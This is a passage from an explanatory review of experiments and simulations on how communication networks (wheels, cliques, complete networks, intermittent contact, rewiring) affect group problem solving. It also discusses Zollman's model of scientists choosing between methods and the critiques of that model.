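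Clustering also reduced repetition among people with the same number of contacts. Those whose contacts all knew one another received fewer repeats than those whose contacts were strangers to one another. This is surprising, because contacts who know one another might be expected to pass on the same news, but they apparently noticed what had already been shared. Each additional contact, however, increased the number of repeats.

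The effect on theories was proportionally larger. Groups in the rewired network entered about six more theories than groups in the caveman network, or 18% more (p = 0.013), and groups in the ring had a similar lead (p = 0.029). The form had seven boxes, four of them for when the attack would happen, so six extra theories is just under one more per box.

Copying probably explains part of the difference. People in clustered positions copied their contacts' answers more (p = 0.048), and the answers they copied were more likely to be wrong (p = 0.035). People with many contacts also copied more, but they were no more likely to copy wrong answers. At the level of whole groups, the networks did not differ significantly in how much people copied.

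But a group may also enter many theories because its members know too little. A person with one clue about the target may guess an embassy, then a church, then a power plant, and all of these guesses are included in the count of theories. A person with all five clues enters the right answer and keeps it. Some of the extra variety in the rewired network and the ring may therefore reflect slower progress rather than a wider search that would have helped later.

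### Did the clustered groups solve more?

Groups in the caveman network earned the most. The rewired groups earned about 9% less (p = 0.046) and the ring groups 17% less (p = 0.002). Path length doesn't explain this order, since the rewired network had the shortest paths and the ring the longest.

Clustering doesn't fully explain it either. The hierarchy was the most clustered of the four networks, yet its groups did not earn significantly more than the rewired groups. The case for clustering therefore depends heavily on one comparison, between 17 caveman games and 14 rewired ones, and its p-value was just below the usual threshold. Practice mattered far more than the network, as groups playing for the second time earned 118 cents per minute more than beginners, over three times the difference between the caveman network and its rewired version.

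Groups in the rewired network also shared the fewest facts, and one member's pay had no correlation with another's. People in the same group normally do well or badly together because they share what they find. Shortcuts reduce the number of steps between people, but a fact travels along them only if someone at each step decides to pass it on. Members of a clique may pass facts on more readily because they can see who still needs them.

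Shore and colleagues suggest that people should share their raw facts within clusters but keep their working theories to themselves. They recognise that this is difficult because people's theories guide their search for facts. For example, an engineer looking for a better coating for electronics won't read about the sugar content of fruit unless she already suspects it matters. Their experiment did not test the suggestion, since everyone who could share facts could also see theories.

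They also propose that clustering could reconcile Lazer and Friedman's simulation with the oil-field game. The simulated agents explored least in the complete network, where clustering is highest, and the oil-field players explored least in the long-path networks, which were also the most clustered. This is possible, but the oil-field game can't separate the effect of clustering from that of path length.

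### When the first clues are wrong

Agreeing early does a group little harm if the early facts point toward the right answer. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) designed a murder mystery in which the early facts did not point that way, and reported the experiment in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*. Their working paper later appeared in a journal as *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment* (Bernstein, Shore and Jang, 2023).

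The researchers recruited 1,620 people online and placed them in groups of nine. Each game lasted fifteen minutes. For the first five, searches turned up only clues that implicated an innocent suspect. New clues then made it possible to identify the real murderer, but fewer than 10% of people did so in the next five minutes, while most had entered the innocent suspect. After ten minutes, everyone received a message that clearly ruled him out, which left groups five minutes to abandon the false theory.

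The researchers compared six assigned networks, with 30 groups in each. In the wheel, one person at the hub was connected to eight others. In the core-periphery network, three central people were connected to one another and to the people around them, who had no ties among themselves. In one variant of this network, information flowed mainly outward from the core, and in another it flowed mainly inward. The other two were the complete network and a network of three connected cliques with three people each. For a seventh condition, the researchers drew random sets of nine from people who had received nothing from anyone.

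| Network | Members with the right answer at the end, average | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Core-periphery, both directions | 4.4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Core-periphery, mainly inward | 4.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Complete | 3.5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Three cliques | 3.2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| No contact | 3.2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Core-periphery, mainly outward | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The complete network produced both very good and very bad results. On average, 3.5 members of a group ended with the right answer, but in about half of the groups at most one did. The standard deviation was 3.4, compared with 1.4 among people without contact. A standard deviation of 1.4 is also what we would expect if nine people each had an independent 35% chance of being right. Members of the complete network mostly moved to the right answer together or stayed with the wrong one together.

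The wheel helped mainly by preventing bad results. Among weaker groups, at the 25th percentile, complete networks had about 61% fewer correct members than wheels (p < 0.01), but at the 75th percentile the two were practically equal. On average, wheels had 1.2 more correct members than complete networks, a difference just short of the usual level of significance (p between 0.05 and 0.1). The wheel's advantage was clearer over the three cliques and over having no contact.

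### How the hub helped

In the 1950s puzzles, the wheel helped by bringing all the facts to one person. In the murder mystery, it also helped by keeping the other eight apart. Shore, Bernstein and Jang found that people who saw eight contacts agree on an answer gave the same one 85 to 100% of the time. People at the edge of a wheel, who could see only the hub, agreed with that person about 55% of the time. Some of them were therefore already considering other suspects or willing to change their minds when the decisive clue arrived.

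The hub could see all their answers. On average, hubs saw 3.1 different solutions at a time, compared with 2.4 for people in the complete network, although both had eight contacts. Hubs were rarely the first to find the murderer but were especially likely to be the third, after two people at the edge had already switched. Once the hub had the right answer, 64% of those who did not yet have it went on to adopt it, compared with 29% when the hub did not have it.

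These observations fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a group with many capable members would have both a well-informed hub and more people who found the answer anyway. The one-way networks are better evidence, since the researchers assigned the direction of the ties. When information flowed mainly outward, members of the core could not learn much from the edge, and only 32% of them ended with the right answer, compared with 51% of core members in the two-way core-periphery network and 57% of hubs in the wheel. When information flowed mainly inward, 49% of core members ended with the right answer, but they had few ways to pass it on, and very successful groups were less common.

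Centralisation therefore helped when people at the centre could both receive information from those at the edge and send it to them. A popular social media account that has thousands of followers but follows few of them back is closer to the outward network, which had the lowest average in the experiment.

A tight core also weakened the benefit. Groups in the core-periphery network did better than those with no contact, but not clearly better than those in the complete network. The three central people could see one another's answers as well as those from the edge, and could reinforce each other's belief in the wrong suspect. This matters because informal networks more often have a central group than a single hub.

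Shore, Bernstein and Jang conclude that centralisation avoids the trade-off between keeping ideas varied and spreading the good ones, as they have also claimed for intermittent contact. This conclusion is somewhat too strong. The wheel clearly avoided the worst outcomes, but its average lead over the complete network is uncertain, and in both networks many people still had the wrong answer five minutes after a message had ruled it out.

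The three cliques did no better than people without any contact, whereas the four cliques of the caveman network had done best with the terrorist plot. Many details differed between the two experiments, but the most obvious reason for the different results is the false lead. People in cliques are good at sharing what they find and quick to agree on what it means, which is useful when the facts accumulate steadily but harmful when the early ones mislead. The wheel's few ties can't explain its success by themselves, since people in the cliques also had few contacts.

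The person at the hub was also a random participant, who had no status and no theory to defend except the one she had entered a few minutes earlier. The head of a real organisation may be more attached to her own ideas, and her staff may not tell her when they disagree. The experiment shows the effect a central position can have when the person in it is willing to learn from the others.

### Finding names for strange shapes

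Reagans and colleagues returned to the symbol puzzle of the 1950s and made it harder. Each of five team members received a card with five of six possible shapes. Each card lacked a different shape, so exactly one shape appeared on all five. Finding the shared shape is easy with stars and circles, because each person can say which symbol is missing. The new version used tangrams, abstract figures that have no agreed names, so the team first had to invent a vocabulary.

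MIT researchers ran a similar experiment in 1952, using marbles whose mixed colours were hard to describe. Teams in decentralised networks were more likely to develop a common language, and a common language made teams more accurate.

The new experiment placed each of 77 five-person teams in one of four networks: a wheel, a complete network, and two networks in which two central members, called brokers, each had ties to the other three. In one of these last two networks, the brokers could also talk to each other. Teams had 75 minutes for fifteen rounds and learned after each round whether all members had chosen the right shape.

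Reagans and colleagues measured how far a team had developed a shared language by calculating how similar each message was to the one before it. To compare messages, they represented each one as a list of numbers based on which words tend to occur together. By this measure, teams in the wheel developed a shared language most slowly. Over fifteen rounds, the estimated similarity rose by about 0.03 in the wheel, 0.07 in the complete network and 0.08 in the network with connected brokers.

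But a shared language helped much more in the wheel. An increase of 0.05 in similarity nearly doubled a member's odds of choosing the right shape in the wheel, but raised them by only about 14% in the complete network. Reagans and colleagues attribute this difference to how names spread. Three of the six shapes look somewhat like a rabbit. If someone in a complete network calls one of them "bunny", everybody may adopt the name at once, although it could mean any of the three. In a wheel, people at the edge keep using their own names for longer, and the hub can choose a clearer one, such as "graduate".

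Teams with connected brokers were the most accurate overall, followed by the wheel, the disconnected brokers and the complete network. The complete networks came last although their members exchanged the most messages, 94 per round compared with 71 for teams with connected brokers. This ranking goes against Shaw's rule that decentralised groups do better on complex tasks.

No single feature easily explains how the four networks ranked. The network with 7 ties came first, followed by those with 4, 6 and 10. Adding a second broker to the wheel made teams worse unless the brokers could talk to each other. That may be a real effect, since two people who can't coordinate might promote different names, but it rests on about nineteen teams per network, and 32 of the 77 teams did not finish all fifteen rounds. The account of how good names arise is even less certain, because the experimenters assigned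 the networks but not the languages, and the similarity measure can't distinguish a clear name from a vague one that everyone repeats.

### Judging ideas without a right answer

An earlier version of this study, *Team Network and Performance* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt), calls the problem unstructured, meaning that nobody can list the possible solutions in advance. This is true of the names, since no name for a tangram is best. The researchers judged the names by whether they helped people pick the right shape, and did not ask anyone to rate them. But each round had one correct answer, which makes the task less open-ended than writing a slogan or planning a research programme.

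In *Effects of Network Connectivity and Diversity Distribution on Human Collective Ideation*, Cao, Dong and colleagues studied groups whose task was to produce ideas. In three sets of experiments, 617 people worked together anonymously on an online social network. The researchers varied the network and the placement of people with different backgrounds, giving people neighbours with similar backgrounds in some groups and mixing backgrounds at random in others.

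Groups tended to explore the most diverse ideas in clustered networks where neighbours had similar backgrounds. This seems to contradict the result for the terrorist plot, where clustered groups proposed fewer theories. Perhaps each cluster in the idea task moved in its own direction because it started from a different background, as separate pairs did in the remedy game. The cliques working on the plot were all trying to explain the same facts, which had only one correct explanation.

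Groups with randomly mixed backgrounds consistently produced the most useful ideas, though these were not the most diverse. Researchers can measure how much ideas differ without knowing which are good, but someone has to judge how useful they are. Such ratings can show that one group's ideas seemed better than another's, but not that either group settled too early and missed a much better idea.

Having more connections did not clearly increase the number or diversity of ideas, or improve the quality of the final ones. It may have improved people's experience of the work, much as Leavitt's participants enjoyed the circle more than the wheel. People's sense of how well a network works may therefore be a poor guide to the group's performance.

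## Does it matter when people are in contact?

Timing mattered in groups of three that searched for short routes on a map. Groups whose members saw one another's routes only every third round found the best route at least as often as people who worked alone, and their average route was about as good as that of groups always in contact. But this result comes from one experiment with one schedule, and the advantage in finding the best route disappeared when people could save their own best work.

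In most of the experiments described so far, participants were connected to the same people throughout the game. In the remedy game, however, pairs worked separately before exchanging visitors, which changed who met whom as well as when.

### Seventeen tries at the shortest route

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, gave people a map of 25 cities and asked for the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start (the travelling salesperson problem). There are about 3 × 10^23 possible routes. The landscape is rugged, with many local peaks, and every improvement requires changing at least two legs at once, because changing only one would break the round trip.

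Each trial had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. In every round, each person entered a route by clicking on the cities in order. In the next round she could see that route and its length, but not her earlier ones. She earned 50 cents for every round in which she entered the best route and nothing for any other route. Exploring could cost a player money in any round of the oil-field game, but here it cost her nothing until she had found the best route.

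The experimenters randomly assigned each group of three people to constant, intermittent or no contact. They tested each level of contact with and without a feature that saved each person's best route, which made six conditions. The analysis covers 514 trials on five maps, or about 86 per condition if they were spread evenly.

| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
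| Rounds in which people saw the others' last routes | 2 to 17 | 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 | None |
| Trials in which the group found the best route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| The same, when people could save their best route | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| Different routes per trial, without saving | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |

Without saving, each group's best route was significantly longer in the constant groups than in the intermittent groups or among people without contact. It is less certain that the intermittent groups were better at finding the shortest possible route. After adjustment for the map, practice and ability, their difference from the constant groups has a p-value of about 0.03. They did not differ significantly from people without contact.

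If we ignore differences between maps and people, a 44.1% chance that at least one of three people working separately finds the best route means that each has a chance of about 17.6%, because 1 − (1 − 0.176)^3 ≈ 0.441. At least one of two such people would find it 32% of the time. Three people in constant contact were therefore about as likely to find the best route as two people working separately.

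The groups ranked differently on average quality. Bernstein and colleagues averaged over all three members and all 17 rounds, using the logarithm of how much longer each route was than the shortest one. Routes exceeded the shortest length by about 42% more in the no-contact groups than in the intermittent ones (p < 0.001). The constant and intermittent groups did not differ significantly. Because this average includes every round, it depends on how early groups improve as well as how good their final routes are.

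### How breaks could help

Suppose Ann's first route is the shortest of the three, but Carl's has a better path through the eastern cities. If they are in constant contact, Bob and Carl can copy Ann's route in the second round. The average route gets shorter at once, but Carl's eastern path is lost, and from then on all three work on a route with the same mistakes.

With intermittent contact, the three work separately for the first three rounds and probably improve different parts of their routes. In the fourth round, Bob can copy Ann's route, which raises the average. Ann has no better route to copy, but she can see that Carl's eastern path is shorter than hers and use it in her own route. They work separately again for the next two rounds, so their routes can diverge before the next comparison.

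Compared with constant contact, the breaks delay the spread of a good route by only two rounds at most, unless somebody finds it at the very end. But during those two rounds people do not see anyone else's better route, so they can work on a worse one without being constantly reminded to give it up. In the data science contests, people stuck on a local peak could not work on a worse solution, because the software undid every change that lowered their score.

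The routes changed as this explanation predicts. In the intermittent groups, members' routes became more alike in rounds with contact and less alike in rounds without it. In the constant groups, they mostly just became more alike.

### The strongest and weakest members

People who were behind improved most when they could see the others' routes after a break, which is what copying would produce. More surprisingly, people who were already ahead also improved most in those rounds. Bernstein and colleagues found that leaders in the intermittent groups had more correct legs available in the others' routes than leaders in the constant groups did. These leaders also made their own routes more like the others' when contact resumed. A route that is worse overall can therefore help a leader if part of it is better.

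"Leader" here means whoever had the shortest route at the time, not the most able person. The comparison also comes from a statistical model the researchers fitted after the experiment to explain the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the difference between the assigned conditions.

They also looked at rounds in which a person had 22 or 23 of the best route's 25 legs correct and nobody in the group had found that route yet. People in the constant groups were this close in 18.5% of rounds but improved from there only 2.9% of the time, so they improved from a close position in 0.54% of all rounds. People in the intermittent groups were close in 10.6% of rounds and improved 8.9% of the time, which gives 0.94%. People without contact improved nearly as often once they were close (7.1%), but they were close in only 8.0% of rounds, which gives 0.57%.

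These figures fit the idea that intermittent groups found good routes while continuing to search. However, a group stuck near the best route adds another close round every time it fails to improve, so getting stuck partly explains the high share of close rounds in the constant groups.

### When people could save their work

The saving feature showed people their best route so far and let them reload it with one click. This raised average quality in all three conditions but reduced the number of different routes by 20 to 29%. With the feature, people in the three conditions found the best route almost equally often.

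Bernstein and colleagues explain that saving routes discourages exploration, much as constant contact does. People who keep returning to their own best routes during a break have fewer new ones to show each other afterwards.

This limits the practical advice that follows from the experiment. Harvard Gazette's *Collaborate on complex problems but only intermittently* (2018) reports that the researchers see parallels in hackathons, in offices with both shared and private spaces, and in "sprints", short periods when a team concentrates on one problem. But programmers in a sprint normally keep every working version of their code, like the participants who could save their routes. For those participants, intermittent contact gave no advantage in finding the best route.

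### One schedule and three people

The intermittent groups differed from the constant ones in both the timing and the amount of contact. They saw one another's routes in 5 rounds instead of 16. Five consecutive rounds of contact, at the beginning or the end, might have worked as well as five spaced out. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't show that the spacing itself was responsible.

It also tested only one interval. Contact every second round might have left too little time for routes to diverge, and contact every sixth round might have left weak members with poor routes for too long. The best interval probably depends on how long it takes to develop an alternative, which may be a few minutes for a route and several years for a scientific theory.

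Groups of three also have almost no network structure. Three people can be connected in only two ways, as a triangle or as a line, with mean path lengths of 1 and 1.33. In a larger group, breaks in contact would lengthen the delays caused by long paths. In a ring of ten with four contacts each, news takes three steps to reach the person opposite. If contacts saw each other's work only every third round, those steps could take up to nine rounds, which might be most of a short experiment.

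Bernstein and colleagues expect no benefit from intermittent contact on smooth landscapes, where exploration isn't needed, or on landscapes so rugged that part of one good solution is useless in another. Almost any thin, isolated peak, like the one in the number-guessing game, would be an example of the second kind. A person there could still gain from being left alone to search, but could not improve her guess by adding part of someone else's.

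### Other rhythms

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the route experiment or a test of a different interval on the same kind of task, though such a study may exist. In 2020, *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* still listed alternating phases of independent and influenced search as future research.

The closest other experiments are about brainstorming and are older than the route experiment. In *Alternate Solo & Team*, Utley quotes the summary of three experiments by Runa Korde and Paul Paulus, in which people produced the most ideas when they alternated between working alone and working in a group. But more ideas do not necessarily mean a better best idea. Knowledge at Wharton's *How group dynamics may be killing innovation* describes an experiment that measured quality, in which students who worked alone first and then together had better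 ideas on average than those who worked as a team throughout. This supports independent work at the start, but not repeated breaks.

*Remote workers should ditch long email chains for bursts of communication* (Nicodemo, 2018) reports Christoph Riedl's finding that remote teams did better work when their messages came in bursts. But in a burst people answer each other quickly, which may simply be a sign that the team is paying attention. The finding doesn't establish that imposing breaks on a team would improve its work.

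### Choosing whom to follow

Contact can also change because people choose new contacts. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues studied this in two online experiments with 719 and 702 people in groups of twelve (*Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, 2020). In each of 20 rounds, participants looked at a new scatter plot and estimated how strongly its two variables were correlated.

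All twelve people in a group saw plots with the same true correlation, but some plots were much harder to read because they had few points or misleading outliers. The participants didn't know whose plots were good. Each person's plots stayed at the same quality for ten rounds, and then the experimenters reassigned the quality levels.

In each round, people first guessed alone. They then saw the answers of up to three others and could revise their own. After that, depending on the condition, they received scores and could choose whom to follow in the next round.

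The first experiment gave everyone full feedback (the scores of all twelve group members) and compared fixed networks with networks that people could rewire. The second let people rewire their networks in every group and varied whether they saw no scores, only their own, or everyone's. Both experiments also included people who worked alone, and they made larger errors than the connected groups.

The table shows how much each addition reduced errors. The group's error is the error of its members' average estimate. The last column covers rounds 6 to 10 and 16 to 20, after people had time to find good contacts.

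| What the experimenters added | Individual error, all rounds | Group error, all rounds | Group error, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewiring, when people saw everyone's scores | −17% | −18% | −40% |
| One's own score, when people could rewire | −7% (not significant) | −11% (not significant) | −29% |
| Everyone else's scores as well | −20% | −16% | −29% |

Rewiring helped because people used the scores to choose whom to follow. With full feedback, the correlation between a person's score and number of followers was 0.62, compared with 0.3 when people saw only their own score and 0.2 when they saw no scores. The networks gradually centred on people with good information and became slightly less centralised after the experimenters reassigned the plots.

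Following the best member can't explain all of the benefit, because the best members improved too. In the first experiment, the people whose initial guesses were best reduced their errors by about 7% after seeing others' answers. Almaatouq and colleagues attribute this to confidence, which they measured by how far people kept to their own guesses:

weight on self = (final guess − neighbours' average)/(first guess − neighbours' average)

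A person who first guesses 0.8, sees an average of 0.5 and finally answers 0.7 gives her own guess a weight of 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67. People tended to give their own guesses more weight when those guesses were accurate. Someone who generally guessed well could therefore accept help on the plots she had misread without giving up many correct answers. Seeing their own scores helped people judge when to do this, which may be why it reduced errors in the later rounds even when they couldn't see anyone else's scores.

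The two experiments don't fully separate the effects of feedback and rewiring. The researchers tested rewiring only with full feedback, and varied feedback only among people who could rewire. To learn whether the effect of each depends on the other, they would also have needed to test fixed networks without feedback. In their simulation, the benefit of rewiring gradually disappeared as information about other people's performance became noisier, but no participants received noisy scores.

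### Estimates and solutions

Estimating a correlation differs from searching for a solution because people can usefully average their estimates. If the true value is 0.6 and two people guess 0.5 and 0.8, their average of 0.65 is closer than either guess. Two travel routes can't be averaged, and the point halfway between two good oil fields may be worthless.

A group that estimates also can't get stuck in the same way, since every round brings a new plot. People carry over knowledge of whom to trust from one round to the next, and past scores were a good guide because each person's plots kept the same quality for ten rounds. In a search problem, the person with the highest score may only have been the first to reach a local peak. If everyone chooses to follow her, rewiring could cause the premature convergence that hurt the complete networks in the data science contests.

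Even for estimates, a network centred on a few people is not always better. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depended on how the group's first guesses were distributed. If most people's first guesses are too low, for example, a few influential members with higher guesses can pull the group toward the truth, but the same influence can pull the group away from the truth if the first guesses are already balanced around it.

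## Has the model of scientists choosing between theories been tested on people?

Nobody seems to have tested Kevin Zollman's model on people under the conditions where it predicts that communication does harm. In the closest experiment, people chose between options with uncertain payoffs, and denser networks led to better choices. This result counts against the model only if the options were very hard to tell apart, because in later simulations, extra ties did little or no harm when the choice was easier.

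The idea that a research community can communicate too much comes mainly from Lazer and Friedman's simulation and Zollman's model. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods instead of searching a landscape. Their test results are noisy, so a good method can look bad for a while. If everyone gives it up then, nobody collects more evidence about it, and the group never discovers its mistake.

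### How the model works

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, took the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. For example, a group of doctors might have an old treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Using the old treatment gives them no information about the new one.

In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1% of the time. The scientists know only that the new method's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each scientist starts by assigning a random probability between 0 and 1 to the new method being better.

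In every round, a scientist uses the new method if her belief is above 0.5 and the old one if it is below. She tries her chosen method 1,000 times and then sees her own results and those of her contacts. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which for this problem is

new odds = old odds × (0.501/0.499)^(successes − failures)

where the odds are her belief divided by one minus her belief, and the successes and failures are those of the new method that she can see. If her belief is 0.51 and the only results she sees are 485 successes and 515 failures, it falls to 0.48, and she goes back to the old method. Such a result is common. Even though the new method is better, it will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46% of rounds.

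A run ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. The scientists report their results honestly and always use the method they think best, even when the group might learn from trying the other one.

### An unlucky round

Zollman illustrates the danger with an example of four medical researchers. C and D initially think the new treatment is better and test it, while A and B use the old one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.6 if the new treatment is worse and 0.4 if it is better, so seeing one result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 2/3.

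| Researcher | Belief before the tests | Belief after seeing only her own result | Belief after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If the four share their results, all of them end below 0.5 and nobody tests the new treatment again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, her belief would have been 0.56, and she would have run another test.

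To extend the example beyond the first round, suppose that each test has a 60% chance of favoring the new treatment and otherwise counts against it. When the four share everything, testing ends once the results against the treatment outnumber those for it by two, because even D then gives up. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)² = 44%. If C and D work alone, D still has a 44% chance of giving up, and C, who gives up when she is only one result behind, has a 67% chance. The treatment is then abandoned only if both give up, and because they see separate results, the chance of that is 0.44 × 0.67 = 30%.

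If the four were completely isolated, however, A and B would never learn about the new treatment. Suppose instead that they form a line in the order C, A, B, D. After the unlucky first round, C gives up, but D hasn't seen C's result and tests again. If D's next two tests favour the treatment, B's belief rises to 0.59 and B begins testing too. A network with few ties can therefore keep a method from being abandoned after a run of bad luck and still let good results spread, though slowly.

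### Speed against reliability

Zollman compared three kinds of network in small groups, with 10,000 runs for each. Groups were most likely to settle on the better method in a ring, where everyone had two contacts. They did worse when one member of the ring also had ties to everybody else, and worst in the complete network. (Zollman calls the ring with a central member a wheel, but unlike the wheel of the 1950s puzzles, it also has ties around the rim.) The order was reversed for speed, with the complete network fastest.

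The complete network is faster than the ring because each scientist receives more evidence. A set of 1,000 trials produces on average only two more successes than failures, so raising a belief from 0.5 to 0.9999 takes about 1,150 sets. If all ten scientists use the new method, each sees ten sets per round in a complete network and needs about 115 rounds. In a ring, each sees only three sets per round and needs about 380 rounds.

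Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the networks of six, density predicted reliability better than any other common measure, with denser networks doing worse. Clustering also reduced reliability somewhat. It made no difference how unequally the ties were distributed, so the harm in the second network came from its extra ties and not from having a scientist at the centre. Four of the five most reliable networks would split in two if they lost any tie.

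The networks of six succeeded between 80 and 90% of the time, and when they did, they took from about 200 rounds to well over 1,000. When the new method gave disappointing results, about four times as many scientists switched in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one scientist was still using the new method, the complete network was also almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

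These figures all apply to cases where the new method is better. If it is worse, the scientists in every network eventually abandon it, and they do so sooner in better-connected networks. The average benefit of having few ties therefore depends on how often new methods are improvements. If one in five new methods is an improvement, a network that settles on the better method 10 percentage points more often in those cases is right only 2 points more often overall, and it is slower whether the new method is better or worse.

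### Keeping both methods in use

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, an article that most people cite as 2010, argued that a group can also avoid giving up too early if its members have extreme initial beliefs. In this version, a scientist no longer chooses between two possible rates for the new method. Her belief is a beta distribution, which gives some weight to every rate between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, work like successes and failures that she has already seen, so after s successes and f failures her estimate of the rate is

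(α + s)/(α + β + s + f)

A scientist who starts with α = 3 and β = 1 expects a success rate of 75%. If she then sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials, her estimate drops to 48% and she returns to the old method. Another scientist, who starts with α = 3,000 and β = 1,000, also expects 75% but holds that belief much more firmly. After the same results, her estimate falls only to 70%, so she keeps using the new method.

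A group with many ties and stubborn members can therefore keep testing both methods long enough to find the better one. But if stubborn members have few ties, they keep disagreeing and never settle on the truth. Zollman concludes that a group needs diversity only for a time. This is a weaker argument for sparse networks than the one in the 2007 article, because sparse networks are now only one of two ways to get the same benefit.

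### When fewer ties stop helping

In 2007, Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same however much the methods differed. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested this in their paper *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* They repeated his simulations, varying the better method's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per round from one to several thousand, and the group's size from 4 to 100. They compared only the ring and the complete network, and ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

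The ring's advantage appeared in a small part of this range. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, it was less than 2 percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and gone at 52.5%. Luck explains this well, because the ring helps by limiting the spread of unlucky results, which become rarer as the new method's success rate rises. A method with a 51% success rate has fewer than 500 successes in about 25% of rounds, compared with only about 5% for a method with a 52.5% rate.

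More data per round has the same effect. With 10,000 trials, the 51% method looks worse than the old one only about 2% of the time. Larger groups are also less likely to be misled, because their members pool more results. If 5 scientists each run 1,000 trials of the 50.1% method, they get more failures than successes in total in about 44% of rounds. With 50 scientists, this drops to 33%.

The delay caused by having few ties, however, grows with the size of the group. With 100 scientists and a new method that succeeds 50.1% of the time, scientists in a complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, and those in a ring found it in every run. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as long as the complete network, which took 20.

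In this model, Rosenstock and colleagues found that using the ring instead of the complete network either made the final answer more reliable or made no visible difference. The objection is therefore about how often the benefit of fewer ties matters. That depends on how hard real scientific questions are in the model's terms, which they say nobody knows because the model leaves out so much of real research.

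They also point out that the advice to communicate less is odd, because it applies when good data are scarce and yet tells scientists to ignore some of the data they have. They suggest that scientists could instead demand more evidence before dropping a theory. In the example with four researchers, suppose that everyone shares all results but continues with the new treatment until she thinks it less than 25% likely to be better. Testing then ends only when results against the treatment outnumber those for it by five. The chance of this is (2/3)⁵ = 13%, compared with 44% under the original rule and 30% when C and D work alone. But some researchers must then use a treatment they think is probably worse, and they will take longer to abandon one that really is worse.

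Zollman doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, but he cites their article in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 review of the field, and accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on how difficult the problem is. He adds that limiting communication can have serious drawbacks, including slower agreement and sometimes polarisation. The two sides perhaps never disagreed very much. An early draft of *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* called reducing connectivity a "robustly poor recommendation", a phrase dropped from the published version, but the draft also noted that Zollman's later papers did not recommend fewer ties in general.

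### What happens if scientists explore

Another problem with testing the model on people is that its prediction reverses if the scientists explore often enough. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated groups of eight agents who usually took the action with the best average payoff so far but sometimes explored by trying the other one. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, groups in a ring earned more than groups in a complete network when agents rarely explored, and less when they explored often. In Rosenstock and colleagues' own simulations, the ring groups earned more when agents explored 5% of the time, and the complete-network groups earned more when they explored 35% of the time. Here too, the differences shrank as the better action became easier to recognise.

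Curious agents never abandon an action completely, so a run of bad luck does no permanent harm, and the complete network keeps its advantage of spreading information quickly. Without knowing how much people explore, we can't say which network the theory predicts will work best for them. An experiment in which the complete network does best might contradict the 2007 model and confirm the later one.

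### The closest experiment with people

Hofstra, Corten and Buskens (2015), in *Learning in social networks*, studied people who chose among options without knowing how profitable each was, and who could learn from their own results and from others in their network. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player doesn't know which of several machines pays best, and learns about a machine only when somebody plays it. Zollman's model is a bandit problem with two machines, in which the players already know how well one of them pays.

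The researchers first used computer simulations to predict how networks affect choices, then tested the predictions in a laboratory. People in denser networks made more profitable choices. Centralisation, the extent to which ties are concentrated on a few people, had no effect. Individuals also did better when they had more contacts, but it didn't matter how often they lay on the shortest routes between other people.

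The result for density is the opposite of what Zollman predicted for hard problems. The result for centralisation matches his simulations, in which unequal ties also made no difference. The benefit of having more contacts isn't evidence for or against his prediction about density, because in his model, too, a scientist can gain from seeing more results even though the group suffers when everyone sees them.

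The density result may not contradict the model, for several reasons. The most important is that the experimental task may have been too easy. In Zollman's model, the methods' success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and the ring's advantage almost vanished when they differed by a full point. Experimenters usually choose payoffs that people can learn to tell apart in an hour or two, and it isn't clear that the options in this experiment were close enough for the model to predict any harm from density.

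The outcomes also differ, because Zollman counted the groups that ended up with the better method, while a measure of profitable choices probably also depends on how quickly groups find it. Suppose that 80% of dense groups find the better option after 5 rounds, that 90% of sparse groups find it after 15, and that everyone uses the worse one until then. Over 20 rounds, the dense groups make the better choice 60% of the time (0.8 × 15/20) and the sparse groups only 22.5% of the time (0.9 × 5/20). Over 200 rounds, the sparse groups are ahead by 83% to 78%. Which network does better can therefore depend on the outcome measured and the length of the game. The oil-field game, which also paid players in every round, had a similar problem.

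Finally, people may explore more than the scientists in Zollman's model do. The experiment is still evidence that denser networks can help people with uncertain choices, and it should make us more doubtful of any claim that they generally hurt. It does not show what happens in the narrow range of problems for which Zollman predicted harm.

### Other experiments with uncertain payoffs

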